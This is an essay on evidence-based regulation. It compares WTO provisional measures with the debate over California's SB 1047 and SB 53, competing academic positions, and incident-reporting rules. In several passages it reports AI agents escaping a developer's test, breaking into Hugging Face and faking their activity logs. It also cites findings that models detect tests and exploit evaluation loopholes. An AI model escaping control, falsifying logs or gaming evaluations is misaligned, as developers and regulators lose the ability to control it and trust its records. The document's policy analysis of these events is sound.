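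A possible reason for this was that some varieties might absorb more of the gas than others, leaving less to kill the insects. But the United States argued that no evidence showed that a treatment effective on one variety would fail on another. Test results differed somewhat, though the experts advising the WTO panel did not find that variety was the cause.

The panel and the Appellate Body agreed that Japan lacked sufficient scientific evidence for its testing requirement. Japan's fallback argument was that the requirement was a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The panel found that it failed the last two of that article's four conditions, so there was no need to decide the first two.

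Japan had collected successful test results for individual varieties, but they did not show whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked, which was the central question. The panel considered this missing information relatively easy to collect. Japan also had a duty to review the requirement from January 1, 1995, when the agreement took effect, and had not done so by the time of the dispute.

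The Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including the kind of measure and how hard the evidence is to get, and it set no general deadline. This makes sense because a fumigation experiment takes much less time than a cancer study. But it means a government can't be sure it has taken too long until it loses a case.

Japan abolished the testing requirement at the end of 1999, five years after its duty to review began and more than two and a half years after the United States filed its complaint.

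### Do provisional measures get reviewed?

Japan's case shows that the duty can lead to the removal of an unjustified measure, but a foreign government with an export industry had to enforce it. Domestic consumers and businesses cannot bring a WTO case. No government appears to have won a dispute by showing that its measure met all four conditions, so there is also no approved example of a good review.

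Several disputed measures have lasted a very long time:

- **Hormones in beef.** In 2003, the European Union made its ban on one growth hormone permanent and its ban on five others provisional. Its food safety agency looked at new studies in 2007 and saw no reason to change earlier assessments. In 2008, the Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding against the provisional ban but could not settle whether the ban was lawful. The ban was still in force in 2025.
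- **Genetically modified crops.** Six European countries restricted crops that the EU had approved. A WTO panel ruled against them in 2006, because the EU's own risk assessments showed that the evidence was sufficient. After a 2015 change in EU law allowed bans on growing such crops for reasons other than safety, all six used it.
- **Fish from Japan.** In 2013, South Korea banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures after the Fukushima nuclear accident. A panel found in 2018 that Korea had not met the conditions of Article 5.7. The Appellate Body set that finding aside in 2019 because Japan had not made a claim under the article. Korea still had the ban in 2025.

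A provisional measure may last for good reason. If a proper review confirms the danger, the government should keep the measure and stop calling it provisional. Disputes are also a biased sample, because nobody sues over a restriction that a government lifts on time. These cases show that the duty to review does not reliably prevent provisional measures from becoming permanent, but they can't show what share of them do.

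Enforcement has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now often avoid a binding result by filing an appeal, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear it.

The EU's own response to Fukushima worked better. Its first emergency controls on Japanese food, in March 2011, were due to expire after about three months, which forced officials to decide whether to renew them. Later versions had review dates. Ending the controls still took twelve years, but the EU gradually removed products and regions as test results improved, and lifted the last controls in August 2023. Officials also had a clear measurement, the level of radioactivity in food, and thousands of tests.

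A review should repeat the test that justified the measure, using current numbers. Suppose a developer switches on the filter from the first section's invented example when the threat has a 10% chance of being real. If six months of research lowers that chance to 2%, below the break-even point of 5%, keeping the filter on would have an expected net cost of $2,400 a day, or about $876,000 over another year.

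Whoever adopts a provisional rule has little reason to look for evidence against it. Japan's failure suggests naming in advance the question the research must answer, and the EU's food controls suggest adding an expiry date. For an AI filter, this could mean that the rule lapses after six months unless someone outside the team that wrote it reviews the results and renews it. Automatic expiry is risky when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a busy reviewer could let a necessary safeguard lapse. In that case, it would be safer to keep the rule in force and disclose that its review is overdue.

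## The dispute over evidence-based AI regulation

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have been the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The bill would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut the models down. Newsom wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Eight members of Congress had already told him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

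At the time, no advanced AI model was known to have caused a catastrophe, and the bill's supporters wanted a law in place before one did. Much of the argument since then has been about which kinds of law need strong evidence and who should have to produce it.

### Who wants the evidence first

The best-known academic call for evidence came from Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors in 2024. Casper and colleagues quote the group's main condition, that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want "highly committal policy". Bommasani's group asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology, and for a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses.

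The newsletter Transformer pointed out that such a blueprint closely resembles the if-then commitments in AI companies' safety policies. People who disagree about whether a dangerous ability will appear can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. If it never appears, developers lose little more than the cost of testing for it.

Deciding what counts as evidence is a harder problem. Health policy relies mostly on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theoretical forecasts. AI policy has no settled standard. Bommasani helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. By that standard, a well-supported threat model could count as evidence, though it would not under a published-evidence requirement.

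### What a high bar leaves out

Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable but argue that the available evidence on AI is biased. A government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will therefore neglect some risks more than others.

One bias favours risks with a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the earlier successes made engineers complacent. The history is a little different, and arguably supports their case better. Earlier shuttle flights had returned with damaged booster rocket seals, and engineers advised against launching in cold weather, but managers launched because the evidence of danger fell short of proof.

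Evidence is also biased towards what is easy to measure. A researcher can quickly test whether a chatbot makes openly prejudiced statements, and a developer can train it to stop. The same chatbot may still associate certain groups with worse jobs or character traits in ways that are much harder to detect. A regulator who relied only on the test for open prejudice could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

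The third concern is who controls the evidence. Developers decide which test results to release, and they also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The article later stated that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

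### How well does the tobacco comparison hold?

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject removed and ask readers to guess which industry each defended. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The other quotation comes from the 2024 letter against SB 1047.

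The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't help much in judging who is right, because someone who honestly doubts a poorly supported claim would use much the same words as a lobbyist denying a well-supported one.

The evidence was also stronger for the harm of smoking in 1965 than for catastrophic risk from AI in 2024. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing a well-supported finding. The case for catastrophic AI risk rested mainly on laboratory tests and threat models. Tobacco companies also publicly denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies say theirs might be.

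The comparison works better when applied to who controls the evidence. AI developers know a great deal about their models that outsiders do not. Casper and colleagues point out that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to write dangers down. The same fear may also discourage developers from answering jailbreak reports.

Their examples are also all early warnings that turned out to be right. Saccharin is a counterexample. In 1977, after studies linked the sweetener to bladder cancer in rats, Congress required a warning label on foods containing it. Later research indicated that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not occur in humans, but Congress kept the requirement until 2000.

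### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. His firm invests in AI, so he has an interest in how it is regulated, but that does not affect whether his argument is sound. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, a law that restricts only AI models imposes costs and prevents little harm.

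*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, makes a related case for SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed in 2025. It praises the law for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It argues that experts do not yet agree on how to define dangerous behaviour in a model, so rigid technical requirements would probably lock the wrong standard into law. Transformer, which is much more worried about catastrophe, also thought in 2024 that it was too early to write specific if-then triggers into law.

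Rules can also favour large companies. Suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $20 million. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, Fortune asked whether tougher rules would protect OpenAI from competitors. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring less of smaller developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, those that exceed only the law's computing power threshold need to publish just a high-level report.

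The strongest reason to wait is that a mistaken rule may be hard to remove, as the saccharin label was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent $400 million of harm a year if a threat is real. The chance that it is real is 30%. The rule passes the test for acting early, because 30% of $400 million is more than $100 million. But a year of research might settle whether the threat exists. The table gives the expected net benefit over ten years:

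| Choice | Research settles the question after a year | The question stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and remove it if the threat proves false | $830 million | $200 million |
| Adopt the rule now with no way to remove it | $200 million | $200 million |
| Adopt the rule only after proof | $810 million | $0 |

Waiting for the research loses $20 million if legislators can easily remove the rule, but gains $610 million if they cannot. So people who expect bad laws to last have a good reason to want more evidence first, even if they take the threat just as seriously.

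But waiting gains nothing if the proof never comes, and Anthropic's long time in the grey zone suggests that it might not. The example also assumes that society can recover from whatever happens in the first year.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why governments face the evidence dilemma mentioned in the first section. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately recommends no particular policy.

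The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of risks to cybersecurity. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

Waiting a year for better safety tests may not improve the evidence much, and the tests may even become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could pass its safety tests and still have a dangerous ability.

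Even a careful summary of the evidence goes out of date quickly. The report came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defines as having no clear way to regain control. Five months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. This does not contradict the report, because OpenAI did regain control. But a legislator who had read only the report would probably have been surprised.

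The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentioned two approaches that may reduce the dilemma: if-then commitments and requiring evidence of safety before a model is released.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues offer another solution. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason not to delay process rules, because those rules supply the missing evidence.

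They list 15 goals for such rules, including these:

- developers register their most advanced models with the government, whether or not they plan to release them;
- independent assessors test the models and report what access they had, what they did and what they found;
- developers document whether they can shut a model down, and how;
- the government sees the full documents and the public sees redacted versions;
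- courts may compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors;
- employees who report violations get legal protection;
- developers report serious incidents promptly.

The goals are meant to work together. If every developer has to document its tests, a court or journalist can see which developers skipped a test that others ran. This gives each developer a reason to run the test. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, and the United States had adopted one.

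Some critics object that the rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

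The second answer is better than the first. A promise by OpenAI is weak evidence of the cost to a small company, and an independent assessment that takes two months can delay a launch as much as a substantive rule would. A duty to report can also discourage testing. If a company has to disclose only the risks it has assessed, and no law sets a minimum for the assessment, it can avoid disclosing a risk by not testing for it.

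Bommasani's group largely agrees with Casper and colleagues about producing evidence. Its 2024 article also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in these. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions, and he and Casper were both in the writing group of the 2026 safety report. The two groups disagree mainly about what is more likely to go wrong. Bommasani's group warns against strong measures with weak support, while Casper and colleagues worry that opponents will use that warning to block mild measures too.

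### Reporting duties in force

California's SB 53 is an attempt at such a law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose those precautions so that others can check them.

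Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises the publication duties. Each year, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. Any frontier developer must publish a report on the abilities, limits and risk assessments of a new or substantially changed frontier model before releasing it. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

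Both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also require incident reports. The code applies to companies that sign it and spells out how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The terms below come from the text of SB 53 on CounselStack and from *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025):

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
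| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The chain of events, the harm, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the cause |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office |

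A two-day deadline leaves little time to find the cause of an incident, so the EU's faster reports will probably contain less information at first. California's report is so brief that a developer could complete it without explaining how the incident happened.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. Such duties are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on national provisions for serious incidents, and in 78 of them no rule existed.

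### A break-in that did not have to be reported

The Hugging Face break-in was the first major test of these laws. On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned about it because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and OpenAI explained its role five days later.

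Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already explained why SB 53 might not apply. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law defines require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in injured nobody.

The fourth kind requires no harm, but an incident has to meet several conditions at once:

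1. The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet the first two conditions, but the third would be the hardest to show. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding is much better evidence of deception, but it came more than two weeks after the state had said no report was due.

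SB 53 therefore repeats the main flaw of a published-evidence requirement. A developer must file a report only once it knows that an incident was deceptive and raised the risk of catastrophe, even though the report would help officials determine whether it was and did. Arnold and Llerena conclude that incident reporting should produce this information rather than require developers to have it first.

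They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company could send a short notice while it dealt with the problem and a full account afterwards. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives a good reason not to wait for harm, which is that a developer may notice that a model has been stolen but never see what the thief does with it.

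A wider reporting duty would bring in more trivial reports, and a small state office could miss the serious ones among them. But an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary ban, so the threshold for reporting should be far lower than the threshold for restricting a model, and California set the two closer together than it needed to.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in and says events have proved its critics wrong. The critics were partly wrong, since AI agents did escape their developer's control and attack another company, which many people had dismissed as science fiction. But the mass deaths the bill was mainly meant to prevent have not happened. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the 2024 letter, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill.

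The incident changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). California had waited for evidence and took about two months to respond once it had some.

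### How much becomes public, and when

The public can read the frameworks and model reports as soon as developers publish them, and can notice when one is missing. In September 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog that had earlier challenged the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the Midas Project is right about the law, it could make this complaint only because developers are supposed to publish these documents.

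Nobody outside the government can check the incident reports in the same way. Developers and members of the public submit them through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 exempts both the reports and the summaries from the state's public records law.

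It is therefore hard to find out whether anyone has filed a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services has to produce an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

An incident that the office reviews just after one summary will not appear until the next, about a year later. Even then, an anonymised total might not describe any attack well enough for a developer to cite it in support of a rule.

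Lawsuits may bring out more evidence. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and called it one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the case concerns a problem that "every major AI lab" faces. A court can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish voluntarily, but this usually takes much longer than a year, and the parties may settle before the public sees them.

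Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report could teach others how to repeat an attack, and companies may report less if competitors can read everything. But SB 53 lets officials share incident reports only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so they cannot share them with another developer whose models have the same weakness.
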